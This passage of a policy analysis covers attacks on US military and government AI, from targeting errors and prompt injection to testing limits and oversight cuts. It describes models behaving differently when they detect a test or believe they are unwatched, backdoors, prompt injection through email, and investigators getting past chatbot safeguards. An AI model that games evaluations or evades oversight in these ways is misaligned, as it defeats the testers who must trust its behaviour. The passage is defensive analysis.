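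A 2019 strike in Syria may be an example of the first kind of error. Shabibi (2026) reports in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven's software detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third, who later said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. If Shabibi's account is right, the software correctly found a vehicle and people wrongly judged it hostile, so a better detector wouldn't have helped. An enemy could provoke similar mistakes by sending ordinary traffic past a place it expects its opponent to attack.

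The speed of AI tools makes their output harder to review carefully. In DASH-2, a US Air Force exercise in 2025, human staff wrote three plans of attack in about 16 minutes, while AI tools wrote ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense reported that some of the AI's plans wouldn't have worked. If an officer needed five minutes to check each plan, checking all ten would take 50 minutes, much longer than the staff took to write their three. The officer could save time only by checking fewer plans or checking them less carefully.

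The same arithmetic applies to reviewing targets. If 20 people each spend 12 hours a day on review and there are 1,000 targets a day, each target gets about 14 minutes of one person's time. Kane and Chaudhry cite a claim that Maven has since made 5,000 targets a day possible, which would leave under three minutes for each. In the Lavender investigation, one officer described spending about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

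Centcom's team for preventing harm to civilians shrank from ten people to one, according to ProPublica, although an army could hire more reviewers as their workload grows. Albergotti quotes Jack Shanahan, the founding director of Project Maven, warning of "short-circuiting critical human review". Cheap decoys would add to the pressure on reviewers.

Kane and Chaudhry warn that some operators instead bypass systems they have learned not to trust, and that rushing models into service under the Pentagon's 30-day deployment rule makes this more likely. An enemy also gains if staff begin to ignore correct alerts.

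### Office assistants and poisoned downloads

Public evidence of attacks on civilian agencies' AI is even scarcer, but researchers have found serious vulnerabilities in products that many of these agencies use. In 2025, the security firm Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's emails and files. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot might later retrieve the email while answering an unrelated question and leak internal data. The victim didn't have to click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

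The vulnerability is therefore confirmed, but no use of it against a government has been. It shows that prompt injection can work on a widely sold office product, not only in simulated workplaces.

*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* describes real attacks that used more ordinary methods. In late 2022, someone publicly uploaded a malicious package with the same name as a component of PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building AI models. The standard installer prioritized the public package over the real one, so some developers downloaded it. The malicious package collected usernames, system settings and files from their home folders. In early 2024, researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face. These exploited a common file format that can run code when a user opens the model, and similar files were still appearing a year later.

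These are confirmed attacks on people who build or use AI, though no state has been confirmed to be behind them. The attackers used the model's file, or the software around it, to run their own programs, and none of the attacks relied on a weakness in what a model had learned.

### The shortage of confirmed attacks

There appears to be no public, confirmed case of one state using a machine-learning attack, such as a computed patch or poisoned training data, against a model that another state had in service. The closest case is the tyres that Russia put on its aircraft, but their purpose, their effect and the type of software in the missiles are all uncertain. The pro-Kremlin Pravda websites may be an attempt to influence chatbots, but those chatbots are public products, and the evidence that the websites manipulated them is weak.

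Such attacks may be rare because states have only recently fielded many AI systems that rivals could attack. According to earlier reports relayed by The Decoder, the Iran campaign was the first war in which the US military used AI for targeting on a large scale. But Shabibi writes that the United States fielded many of its systems years earlier than the public knew. Maven was already in use in 2019, so rivals have had at least seven years in which to target it.

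Attacks might also be happening in secret. The attacker has good reason to keep quiet, since the defender would retrain the model if it found out. The defender may not know about the attack, and has reasons to say nothing if it does. The school strike shows how long a military can withhold a full account of even a widely known mistake. A US official told Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that it had struck the site, yet more than 120 days later there was still no final public account.

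The lack of public cases is weak evidence that no attacks have succeeded. If each successful attack had a 5% chance of becoming public, independently of the others, the chance that ten attacks would all stay secret would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The 5% is invented, but the lack of public cases could not rule out a handful of attacks unless the true figure were much higher. It is stronger evidence against hundreds of attacks, since under the same assumptions the chance that 100 would all stay secret is below 1%.

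The remaining explanation is that easier tricks make machine-learning attacks unnecessary. This agrees with RAND's view that simpler methods often work better. It also has the most direct support from the battlefield, where armies have used tyres, paint, wood and bad weather, none of which requires knowing a model's gradients.

That support partly reflects what outsiders can see, however. Satellites photograph tyres on a bomber and journalists publish the pictures, but a few hundred poisoned documents in a training set leave no such visible evidence. For attacks on what a sensor sees, cheap tricks are probably the main reason computed patterns haven't turned up. For poisoning, backdoors and prompt injection, the public record from wars and government offices contains too little evidence to favour any of the three explanations.

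## Official tests and audits

Official testers know the right answers in advance, so they can count mistakes that an army in the field might never discover. But their results cover only the inputs they chose, and an enemy can choose others.

### Stages of testing

Armed forces usually test a system in two stages. Developmental testing checks whether it meets the requirements in its contract. Operational testing checks whether typical users can carry out a mission with it in the conditions they are likely to face, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), part of a review for the US Department of the Air Force (DAF).

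In a developmental test, engineers might run a vehicle detector on 5,000 pictures kept out of its training data and check that it finds 95% of the trucks. In an operational test, a unit would fly the detector over muddy trucks and have its own analysts watch the screen. The operational test could reveal problems that the developmental test can't, such as false alarms so frequent that the analysts turn the sound off. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warns that technical measures of a model may not directly reflect how it performs in operations.

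The same National Academies review found that tests on withheld data can expose an attack that lowers a model's general performance, and that operational tests can expose the effects of weather and terrain. But a model fails either test only if its performance falls below the required level. If the contract requires 95% and a detector normally reaches 98%, an attack could lower its performance by three percentage points and the detector would still pass.

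As the reviewers pointed out in 2023, neither stage is likely to find a backdoor, because nobody can test every possible trigger. They suggested that testers plant a backdoor of their own, trigger it, and check whether the system's monitoring software detects it. This tests the monitoring software but doesn't show whether the supplier's model contains a backdoor planted by someone else.

Red-teaming is the official test closest to what an enemy does, because red teams look for the worst case instead of the average. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that the system is safe, because the team may have lacked time, skill or access to the model. The National Academies recommended turning red teams' discoveries into routine tests, so that every later version gets checked for the same weaknesses.

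The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* says that many AI components are hard to test comprehensively and that the methods and tools for doing so are still emerging.

### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a detector fails on a share f of the inputs it will meet in the field. If testers try n inputs, chosen at random and independently, the chance that they see no failures is

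(1 − f)ⁿ

When the testers do see no failures, they can ask how large f could be before a clean result became very unlikely. If "very unlikely" means a chance of 5%, the answer is approximately

f = 3/n

If a system completes 300 trials without a failure, testers can claim only that its failure rate is below about 1%, the 95% upper bound. A system that failed 1% of the time would still pass all 300 trials about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Supporting a claim that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

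The trials have to be independent. If testers film one parked truck and count each of 300 video frames as a trial, they have something closer to one trial than 300, because the frames are nearly identical.

The test inputs also have to be a random sample of the inputs the system will get in use, and an enemy can make sure they aren't. Suppose the detector always misses trucks under a certain netting, and the netting appears in one in 1,000 of the pictures that the test set is drawn from. There is a 74% chance that none of the 300 test pictures will include it. The testers could then correctly report a failure rate below 1% for the conditions they sampled. If the enemy hangs the netting on every truck, the failure rate in the field is 100%. More random trials would make the testers more likely to find the netting, but the bound still wouldn't apply to inputs that an enemy picks.

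Testers have to repeat each prompt because language models' answers vary, as Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi argue in *AVISE* (2026). Computing time is limited, so testers have to choose between repeating old prompts and trying new ones.

Attackers can repeat themselves too. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

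If each prompt injection has a 1% chance of success, an adversary who plants 100 documents containing them has a 63% chance of getting at least one through, assuming the attempts are independent. An agency whose assistant has resisted 300 randomly chosen injections can't rule out odds close to these, because at 95% confidence its result is compatible with a success rate just under 1%. To show at the same confidence that the chance of at least one of 100 attempts succeeding is below 5%, the agency would have to establish a success rate below about 0.05% per attempt, which takes roughly 5,800 trials with no successful injections.

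Real attempts are rarely independent. In the agent hijacking tests described earlier, success rose more slowly than the formula predicts, but an attacker who learns from each failure can succeed more often than predicted.

### Models that recognise a test

Official tests and audits rely on a system behaving the same way in a test as in service. A language model may behave differently if it detects signs of a test, such as an unrealistic company name or an overly convenient opportunity to misbehave.

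Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 5% of real jobs but never when it suspects a test, and it correctly suspects a test in 90% of test runs. The testers will see a failure rate of 0.5%. In 300 trials, they have a 22% chance of seeing no failures, in which case they would report a rate below 1%, even though the rate in real jobs is 5%. Running more trials wouldn't help, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the 0.5% rate.

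In a 2026 test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a pre-release version of one leading model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. Testers can't easily tell whether this changed the model's behaviour, because they have no run outside a test to compare with. They can make tests harder to recognise by building them from records of real work, and they can compare the results with the model's behaviour after deployment.

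An adversary could deliberately make this problem worse with a backdoor like the one described earlier, which became active only when the agent inferred that nobody was watching. Ordinary image detectors don't reason about their situation, so the main concern with them is still whether the test images resemble those they will process in the field.

### Monitoring systems in service

Some failures appear only after a system has passed its tests. Dirt builds up on a camera, the landscape changes, or a technician updates the sensor's software, and the pictures gradually stop resembling the training data. The National Academies noted that models can't reliably detect when an input is unlike their training data, and therefore recommended separate software to monitor for falling performance while the system runs.

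If such a monitor tracks the model's confidence, it will miss cases like the Air Force program whose confidence stayed high when it was wrong. It could track the number of alerts instead, but a sudden drop might mean either that the enemy has hidden its trucks or that it has moved them away.

A more dependable check is to have analysts look at a random sample of the pictures that produced no alert. Suppose an enemy has hidden 20 trucks from the detector, each in a different picture. If analysts check 1% of the pictures, the chance that they see at least one of the trucks is 18%, calculated with the same formula as the attacker's 63%. If they check 10%, the chance rises to 88%, but they have ten times as much work. Both figures assume that the analysts can spot the truck in any picture they check.

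### Incident reports and attack catalogues

Testers can also learn from failures elsewhere. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reviews the public collections of incident reports. In March 2026, the largest, the AI Incident Database, held 5,499 reports about 1,366 incidents. Nearly every entry has basic facts such as the date, the system and who was allegedly harmed. But the fields for an attacker's intent and the type of failure are optional, and contributors fill them in unevenly, so the database can't provide a reliable count of failures caused by adversaries rather than by accident.

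Another collection, the AI Vulnerability Database, records weaknesses instead of harm. It is much smaller, with 40 vulnerabilities from 2022 and 2023 and ten reports, only two of them from 2025. It focuses on how developers build models and doesn't currently cover what happens after deployment. Both collections depend on people sharing what they know, so they will mostly miss failures on classified networks.

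MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, publishes ATLAS, the best-known catalogue of attacks on AI systems. ATLAS lists the tactics and techniques that attackers use, and is based on ATT&CK, MITRE's widely used catalogue of ordinary hacking methods.

A red team can use ATLAS, or the NIST taxonomy described earlier, as a checklist. Without one, a team of former network hackers might forget to try poisoning, for example. A shared vocabulary also helps two agencies recognise that they have seen the same attack. But a list of known techniques can't include one that an enemy has invented and kept secret.

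The catalogues also don't show how common an attack is. Krawczyk and colleagues cite one analysis that counted 500 attacks in a dataset associated with ATLAS, and another that found 89 real-world scenarios in ATLAS and the AI Incident Database. These totals probably depend more on what each set of researchers counted than on how often anyone attacks AI.

### Medical chatbots at the Pentagon

The Pentagon has published a few results from its own red-teaming. In the autumn of 2024, its AI office and its health officials had more than 200 people, including doctors and health analysts, look for faults in three popular language models. The participants tested the models on summarising doctors' notes and giving medical advice. They recorded more than 800 potential biases and vulnerabilities, according to the Military Health System's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in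 Military Medicine* (2025). DefenseScoop (2025) reports that the organisation Humane Intelligence ran the exercise as part of a programme to bring varied perspectives into AI testing.

That is about four findings per person. The failure rate is unknown because the announcement doesn't give the number of prompts the participants tried. It also doesn't break the findings down by model or rank them by seriousness, so a summary that drops a drug allergy might count the same as an awkward phrase about a patient's age.

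Clinicians are good at noticing medical errors that a security specialist would miss, but they are less likely to discover attacks that depend on how a model works, such as instructions hidden in an uploaded file. The exercise was therefore a better test of the chatbots' safety in ordinary use than of their ability to withstand a hostile intelligence service. It also covered only a small part of military medicine's work on AI, which already included more than 120 projects in January 2024.

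### The Pentagon's testing office

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) approves plans for operational tests of major American weapons and reports the results to Congress. Congress created it in 1983 as a check on the military services, which have an interest in seeing their own programmes succeed. According to the National Academies, a Pentagon directive also requires DOT&E to evaluate whether the autonomous weapons it oversees have been rigorously tested in ways that account for what an adversary might do.

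DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) judged the testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four, similar to earlier years. Common problems included testing a different version from the one troops received, and putting some networks off limits to the people simulating cyber attacks. The version problem is likely to matter a great deal for AI, because a supplier can retrain a model between the test and delivery.

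The office also judged how the weapons performed, where it had enough data.

| DOT&E's verdict | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2016–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective in operations | 4 of 11 (36%) | 89 of 167 (53%) |
| Suitable (reliable, available, safe to use) | 3 of 13 (23%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Survivable against attack | 6 of 12 (50%) | 40 of 132 (30%) |

DOT&E assessed so few systems in 2025 that the changes may be due to chance. Over nine years, a more informative period, fewer than a third of the systems it assessed were fully survivable. Cyber weaknesses were the main reason for poor verdicts in 2025. An attacker who wants to disable a military AI system may therefore find the surrounding computers easier to attack than the model.

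These figures cover weapons of all kinds, and the report's summary doesn't give separate results for AI. Ten department-wide programmes have their own entries, but they don't include Maven, the Pentagon's main targeting software, or GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot portal, though other offices may have tested them. According to the summary, a report to the Senate on testing whether AI systems can survive attack is complete, but the summary gives none of its findings.

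DOT&E had been expanding its work on AI. It reported that in 2024 it developed a shared software platform for testing AI and finished drafting policies meant to allow continuous evaluation after systems are fielded. A manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems was due by early fiscal 2025.

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff and drop any work that the law didn't require. Its authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, according to a letter from lawmakers who want the cuts reversed (Senator Warren's office, 2026). The number of programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year, after staying between 237 and 266 since 2021.

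The cuts only partly explain that second fall. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that some programmes had finished testing, some had ended or merged, and DOT&E had decided that others no longer needed oversight. Even with the shorter list, the office went from about two programmes per civilian post to almost six. The staff counts include administrative staff but not military staff.

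The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the government for Congress. Its report *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) concludes that the changes streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff told GAO that they now oversaw more programmes, programmes in unfamiliar fields, or both. They thought this made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. Stopping a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

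The DOT&E staff who described the risk have an interest in a larger office, and GAO's summary doesn't name a weapon that has failed as a result. But the drop in posts is documented, and the annual report supports their point about expertise. According to the report, measuring the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems requires people who understand software integration and data analysis, and cyber test teams need more people who know AI. DOT&E plans to study which skills the testing workforce lacks.

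Faster ways of buying weapons may leave a larger gap. In February 2026, DOT&E's list included only 15 of the roughly 110 projects on the Pentagon's "middle tier" route, which is meant for quick prototyping and fielding. Staff worried that the services could use this route to avoid some operational tests. In an earlier audit, GAO found that policies for this route and for major weapons largely did not reflect good practices such as involving testers early and testing repeatedly. The policies for software were better, which should help AI projects that the Pentagon buys as software.

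The Pentagon said in its order that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. According to Warren's office, as of May 2026 the department had not provided any analysis to justify them.

By 31 July 2026, the Pentagon had also removed all of DOT&E's unclassified annual reports from the office's website. It has since stopped publishing them, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). *Пентагон закрыл доступ к отчетам об испытаниях оружия* (2026), from the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал, reports that the stated reason was fear that adversaries could use AI to exploit the data.

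The fear has some basis, because AI can gather scattered facts about a weapon's weaknesses much faster than a person can. But the reports were written for the public, and a foreign intelligence service could have copied the old ones years ago, so removing them mainly protects future findings. The law the lawmakers quote requires DOT&E to give Congress an unclassified version of any classified report. They say Congress always meant the public to see that version too.

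### GAO's test of commercial chatbots

GAO also tested AI directly in the spring of 2026, when its investigators covertly tried to get four widely used chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) to help plan attacks that would harm national security or the economy. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November 2026, reports that all four helped, each in less than 12 hours.

The chatbots' safeguards blocked requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but the investigators got around them with common techniques. The investigators then checked through research, surveillance and interviews with experts that the plans were feasible. The chatbots sped up the planning by combining existing information into workable plans within hours instead of weeks or months.

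This test concerns misuse by a chatbot's own users, not an enemy's attack on a system that a government relies on. An analyst's AI assistant could refuse every dangerous request and still follow an instruction hidden in a news story. The four successes also don't establish a failure rate, because the investigators kept adjusting their prompts until something worked.

The result is relevant to how much an agency can rely on a supplier's safeguards. Three of the four chatbots, all except Claude, are also available to American service members through GenAI.mil, though GAO tested the public platforms. The safeguards detected a problem but didn't stop a persistent user. To stop such a user, an agency would need staff to follow up on the first few refusals, because those come before the user succeeds.

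### Britain, NATO and other states

Britain publishes some of the most detailed official test results on commercial models. For its network intrusion tests, for example, AISI reported success rates, costs and a setup error that helped the attacker. These tests don't cover the British military's own systems. The Ministry of Defence's November 2024 directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, sets out who is responsible for an AI system and what assurance it needs throughout its life, but it doesn't include test results. There appears to be no public British record of how particular military AI systems have performed in tests.

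NATO is at an earlier stage. Its revised AI strategy of July 2024 calls for an alliance-wide testing and evaluation network, but most military AI belongs to member states, which decide for themselves what to test and publish. Allies do share some methods. British and Australian staff first attended DOT&E's course for its test officers in 2024, and an American programme lets partner countries use each other's test ranges.

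Elsewhere, the public documents are mostly guidance for civilian systems. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, describes good security practices for each stage of an AI system's life, but Krawczyk and colleagues found no ENISA database devoted to AI vulnerabilities. Japan's AI Safety Institute published the guide to attacks described earlier. China and Russia appear to have released no reports on their own weapons comparable to DOT&E's, so outsiders can't tell whether their military AI is better or worse tested than America's.

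## Policy documents and surveys: what the security framing puts first

Official testers mostly look for the failures their governments tell them to look for. In October 2024, American instructions included errors and attacks as separate entries in a long list of risks. By June 2026, officials were putting speed, protection from adversaries and control over suppliers ahead of most other concerns.

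### The 2024 memorandum

President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) on 24 October 2024. Its full title, as given in the entry *National Security Memorandum on AI* in AGORA's database of AI policies, ends with the aim of fostering AI's "Safety, Security, and Trustworthiness". The memo defined AI safety broadly, as reducing harm from malicious use, failures, accidents and unintended behaviour. It also listed nine kinds of risk for agencies to manage, including poor performance and deliberate manipulation by foreign states and other attackers.

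NSM-25 made the US AI Safety Institute, a civilian body within NIST, the main point of contact for AI companies and gave it the job of arranging voluntary tests of leading models. A companion framework banned some uses of AI, such as removing humans from the president's decisions about using nuclear weapons, and required extra checks for other high-impact uses.

The memo formally stayed in force until June 2026, well over a year into the Trump administration, so much of the change in direction came before its repeal.

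### The renamed institutes

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as cyber attacks and help with making chemical or biological weapons, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a team to study criminal misuse jointly with the Home Office. The institute's chair said security had been the focus from the start.

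In June 2025, the US Commerce Department turned its own institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The new remit covers "demonstrable" risks such as cyber attacks and biological weapons, as well as the search for backdoors and other hidden behaviour in foreign AI. The latter helps explain CAISI's tests of DeepSeek and GLM-5.2.

The American and British institutes changed their names more than their work. The American institute published its agent-hijacking tests in January 2025, before it became CAISI, and the British one still tests whether models behave as their developers intend. Bias is the topic they most clearly dropped, but it can also be a security problem, because an enemy could exploit a detector that works worse in one region than another.

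A month after CAISI got its new name, the White House's AI Action Plan acknowledged that developers poorly understand how leading models work. It warned that the resulting unpredictability makes the models hard to use in defence, where lives are at stake, and recommended research on robustness and control. So the administration was still concerned about unreliable models, but now framed their unreliability as an obstacle to military use.

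### The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy

The Department of War (2026) set out its AI strategy on 9 January in a six-page memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth instructs the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ...".

If "alignment" has its usual meaning in AI research, that a model behaves as intended, Hegseth was telling the department to field models that it knows may misbehave. But the memo never defines the word, and he may have meant agreement among officials. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that he used a similar line in a January speech at SpaceX, right after complaining about slow staffing and committee cycles. The research meaning seems likelier, though, in a memo about AI models. Either way, the sentence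 gives no evidence for its ranking of the two risks and doesn't specify how poor alignment would have to be to justify a delay.

The memo is clearer in its practical orders, which list "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate, along with rules on contracting, hiring and approval to connect software to networks. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any of these requirements that isn't set by law. It can't cancel the operational tests that Congress requires for major weapons, but it could waive a departmental rule about testing a chatbot.

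The memo also orders the Pentagon's AI office to get the latest models to users within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. Thirty days may be enough to test a model with automated attacks, since the 5,800 clean trials calculated in the previous section would require about 190 a day. It is more likely to be too short for an operational test, in which a unit has to learn the system, use it on realistic work and report what went wrong.

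Replacing models frequently has some defensive value, because an attack prepared against one model may fail against its successor. However, the public gets each model first, so a foreign intelligence service can practise attacking it for up to a month before American troops have it. The most transferable attacks in the 2026 contest also worked on several models.

The unclassified memo doesn't discuss data poisoning, prompt injection or other attacks on the Pentagon's own models, though its classified annex might. The measures it requires for its seven leading projects are about how quickly they are deployed and updated. Initial demonstrations were due by July, but the Pentagon missed that deadline and hasn't stated the projects' status, according to Kane and Chaudhry.

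### What became of "Responsible AI"

The strategy also changed the meaning of "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's term for making its systems safe and trustworthy. The department adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020, and in 2022 it listed 64 lines of work to put them into practice. Hegseth's memo redefined the term around models that are "objectively truthful" and free of suppliers' limits on lawful military use. It gave the department 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts.

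In a report of 14 October 2026, GAO looked at how the older approach was faring. The Pentagon's AI office leads on Responsible AI, but the military services and agencies have to do most of the work. In August 2025, the department also moved the office down a level, so its head no longer reports directly to the deputy secretary.

NPR reports that the audit drew on a survey of ten officials working on ten AI projects, some of them for finding targets. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations. Four said their requirements didn't match the Responsible AI guidelines, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The division responsible for helping them had filled three of its ten posts.

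Ten of the 378 projects that the Pentagon had reported by February are too few to establish how common these problems are. Some of the ten were also at an early stage. The six that had identified risks may be the better-run ones, since a team has to look for risks to find them. The three answers about monitoring are more worrying. If nobody monitors a detector in service, an enemy that finds a way past it can keep using that method indefinitely.

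### The assurance clause in NSPM-11

President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, repealed NSM-25 and its associated guidance. The new memorandum has four "pillars": adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Under the assurance pillar, all AI that the military and intelligence agencies adopt must be "designed to be" reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

The words "designed to be" set a requirement for how suppliers build a system, but not a measured level of performance that it has to reach. A supplier could show that it trained a detector on snowy pictures without showing how many trucks the detector finds in snow. The test methods that the memo orders might fill this gap.

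The next sentence of the clause, on sabotage, requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that "no commercial entity or adversary" can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

The government can achieve this with a supplier by running the model on its own computers, controlling the updates and writing penalties into the contract. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects agencies to turn the four pillars into contract terms. With these controls, however, a supplier that discovers a new prompt injection attack may need approval before it can change the model, leaving the weakness open in the meantime.

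The same requirement is close to impossible to meet when it applies to an adversary, who is not bound by a contract and may degrade a detector's performance by hanging netting over a truck. In the experiments on Go programs, image detectors and language models, weaknesses remained after repeated repairs. Read literally, the clause would rule out most of the AI that the memo directs agencies to adopt faster. Officials will probably read it as a ban on remote "kill switches" and a general instruction to keep intruders out.

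The memo's definition of "AI incident response" fits the evidence better. It covers preparing for, detecting and recovering from drops in performance and losses of data, whether "intentional or unintentional", so it applies even when nobody knows the cause. If a detector suddenly stops finding trucks, staff can send analysts back to the raw images before establishing whether dust or an enemy is responsible. But the public text never uses the term after defining it, and it doesn't order any agency to set up an incident response team or report incidents, though the memo's classified annex may.

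Experts disagree about how much NSPM-11 changed. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, once the chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency (NSA), emphasises that testing has moved from a civilian standards body into the defence and intelligence agencies, with assurance as a contract term. In the same piece, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees "more continuity than change", mainly because both memos hold human commanders responsible. Small Wars Journal (2026) also notes that NSPM-11 kept the accountability language but dropped the layers of review before deployment.

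Kane and Chaudhry object that the memo names no office responsible for assurance and directs no money to assurance. This is mostly right. The memo assigns the writing of test methods to the defence secretary, acting through the NSA's director, and to the director of national intelligence, but it doesn't name anyone to run the tests, and its planned AI test range depends on Congress providing funds. Kane and Chaudhry also attribute the 30-day deployment rule to NSPM-11, but it comes from the January strategy. The memo calls only for access "without delay".

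### Which deadlines the government met

NSPM-11 gave agencies 90 or 120 days to carry out most of its orders. The table lists those most directly related to testing and security.

| Document | Due | Public position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revised directive on autonomous weapons | 3 September | No sign of a new version |
| Classified annex | 3 September | Secret, so outsiders can't tell |
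| Joint strategy on AI risk and basic security practices | 3 October | Not public; goes to White House officials first |
| Standard test methods | 3 October | Not public; goes to White House officials first, and may be classified |

The Pentagon probably missed the September deadline for the weapons directive, since it published earlier versions and has not published a new one. The October deadlines are harder to judge because agencies could have delivered both documents on time and White House officials could still be reviewing them.

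The weapons directive, 3000.09, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It dates from 2012. NSPM-11 puts it on a fixed revision cycle for the first time, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The Pentagon has said little about which weapons have gone through the directive's review, as DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) points out.

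One ambiguity in the directive could help an enemy. A "semi-autonomous" weapon may attack only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a drone swarm at a particular formation of tanks, which scatters before the drones arrive. It's unclear whether the drones are then allowed to hunt for single tanks that seem to belong to the formation. Tank crews who knew how the drones were programmed could scatter on purpose, either to make the drones abandon the attack or to draw them towards other vehicles.

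In a June letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) expressed concern about a quick revision that speeds up fielding or compresses testing. One of his six questions, which the Office of Senator Gallego (2026) published, is whether the Pentagon has assessed efforts by adversaries to cause or exploit accidents with autonomous weapons to undermine American basing and overflight rights. An enemy might, for example, lure a drone into hitting a bus in a country that hosts US aircraft. This would do little military damage, but the host government might close the base. None of the experiments described so far measured this kind of political loss.

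### When the supplier is the risk

The rule against suppliers disabling AI systems grew out of the contract dispute that has kept Claude off GenAI.mil. When Anthropic wouldn't drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, President Trump ordered federal agencies to cut ties with it, and in March Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. That category is meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage or subvert a system.

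The Pentagon holds that the government and its commanders decide how to use a system within the law, and that a supplier with its own conditions might later interfere with the system. The company argues that its two limits are reasonable and that the government illegally retaliated against it for defending them in public.

The courts have considered two designations of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, each under a different law. In March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked one. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, Lin found evidence that the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for criticising it in the press. She also held that the Pentagon had not shown that the company's usage limits might lead to sabotage.

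Anthropic challenged the other designation directly in a federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (2026)). In April the court declined to suspend it, while accepting that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026)). At a hearing in May, two of the three judges seemed doubtful that they could second-guess Hegseth (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026)). According to MeriTalk, the spring's split decisions left defence contractors unable to use Claude in their Pentagon work but free to use it elsewhere.

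On 28 August, a federal judge ruled against the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic. The government was likely to appeal, and the Washington case was continuing, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). OECD's *Pentagon Maintains Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk Despite Legal Ruling* (2026) reports that the Pentagon still classed the company as a supply-chain risk as of 3 September.

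The Pentagon's general worry about suppliers is well founded, because whoever trains or hosts a model can change it, and the TrojAI results suggest that a buyer might not notice. This is a reason to check every supplier's models, but it gives no particular reason to suspect a company that stated its limits openly during contract talks. A usage limit could still become an exploitable failure if the supplier built it into the model as a refusal. An enemy who learned what made the model refuse could try to make an ordinary task look forbidden.

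### What Congress has ordered

The defence act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, contains some of the most specific American rules on attacks against military AI. It gave the Pentagon 180 days to write a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity. The policy has to cover prompt injection, tampering with models, copying models by querying them, and attacks through suppliers. The act also requires a security framework for AI contractors, covering risks such as data poisoning and theft, and requires the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's products from its systems.

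Another provision creates a team to develop, by June 2027, a standard way of assessing AI models across the department. The Pentagon is therefore supposed to be fielding new models within 30 days for well over a year before it has a common method for judging them.

The act also sets up a steering committee on the longer-term future of AI. The Institute for Law & AI warns that the committee could lose momentum and miss its reporting deadline unless Congress keeps asking about it. Senator Jim Banks requested a briefing on it in March, with an emphasis on competition with China.

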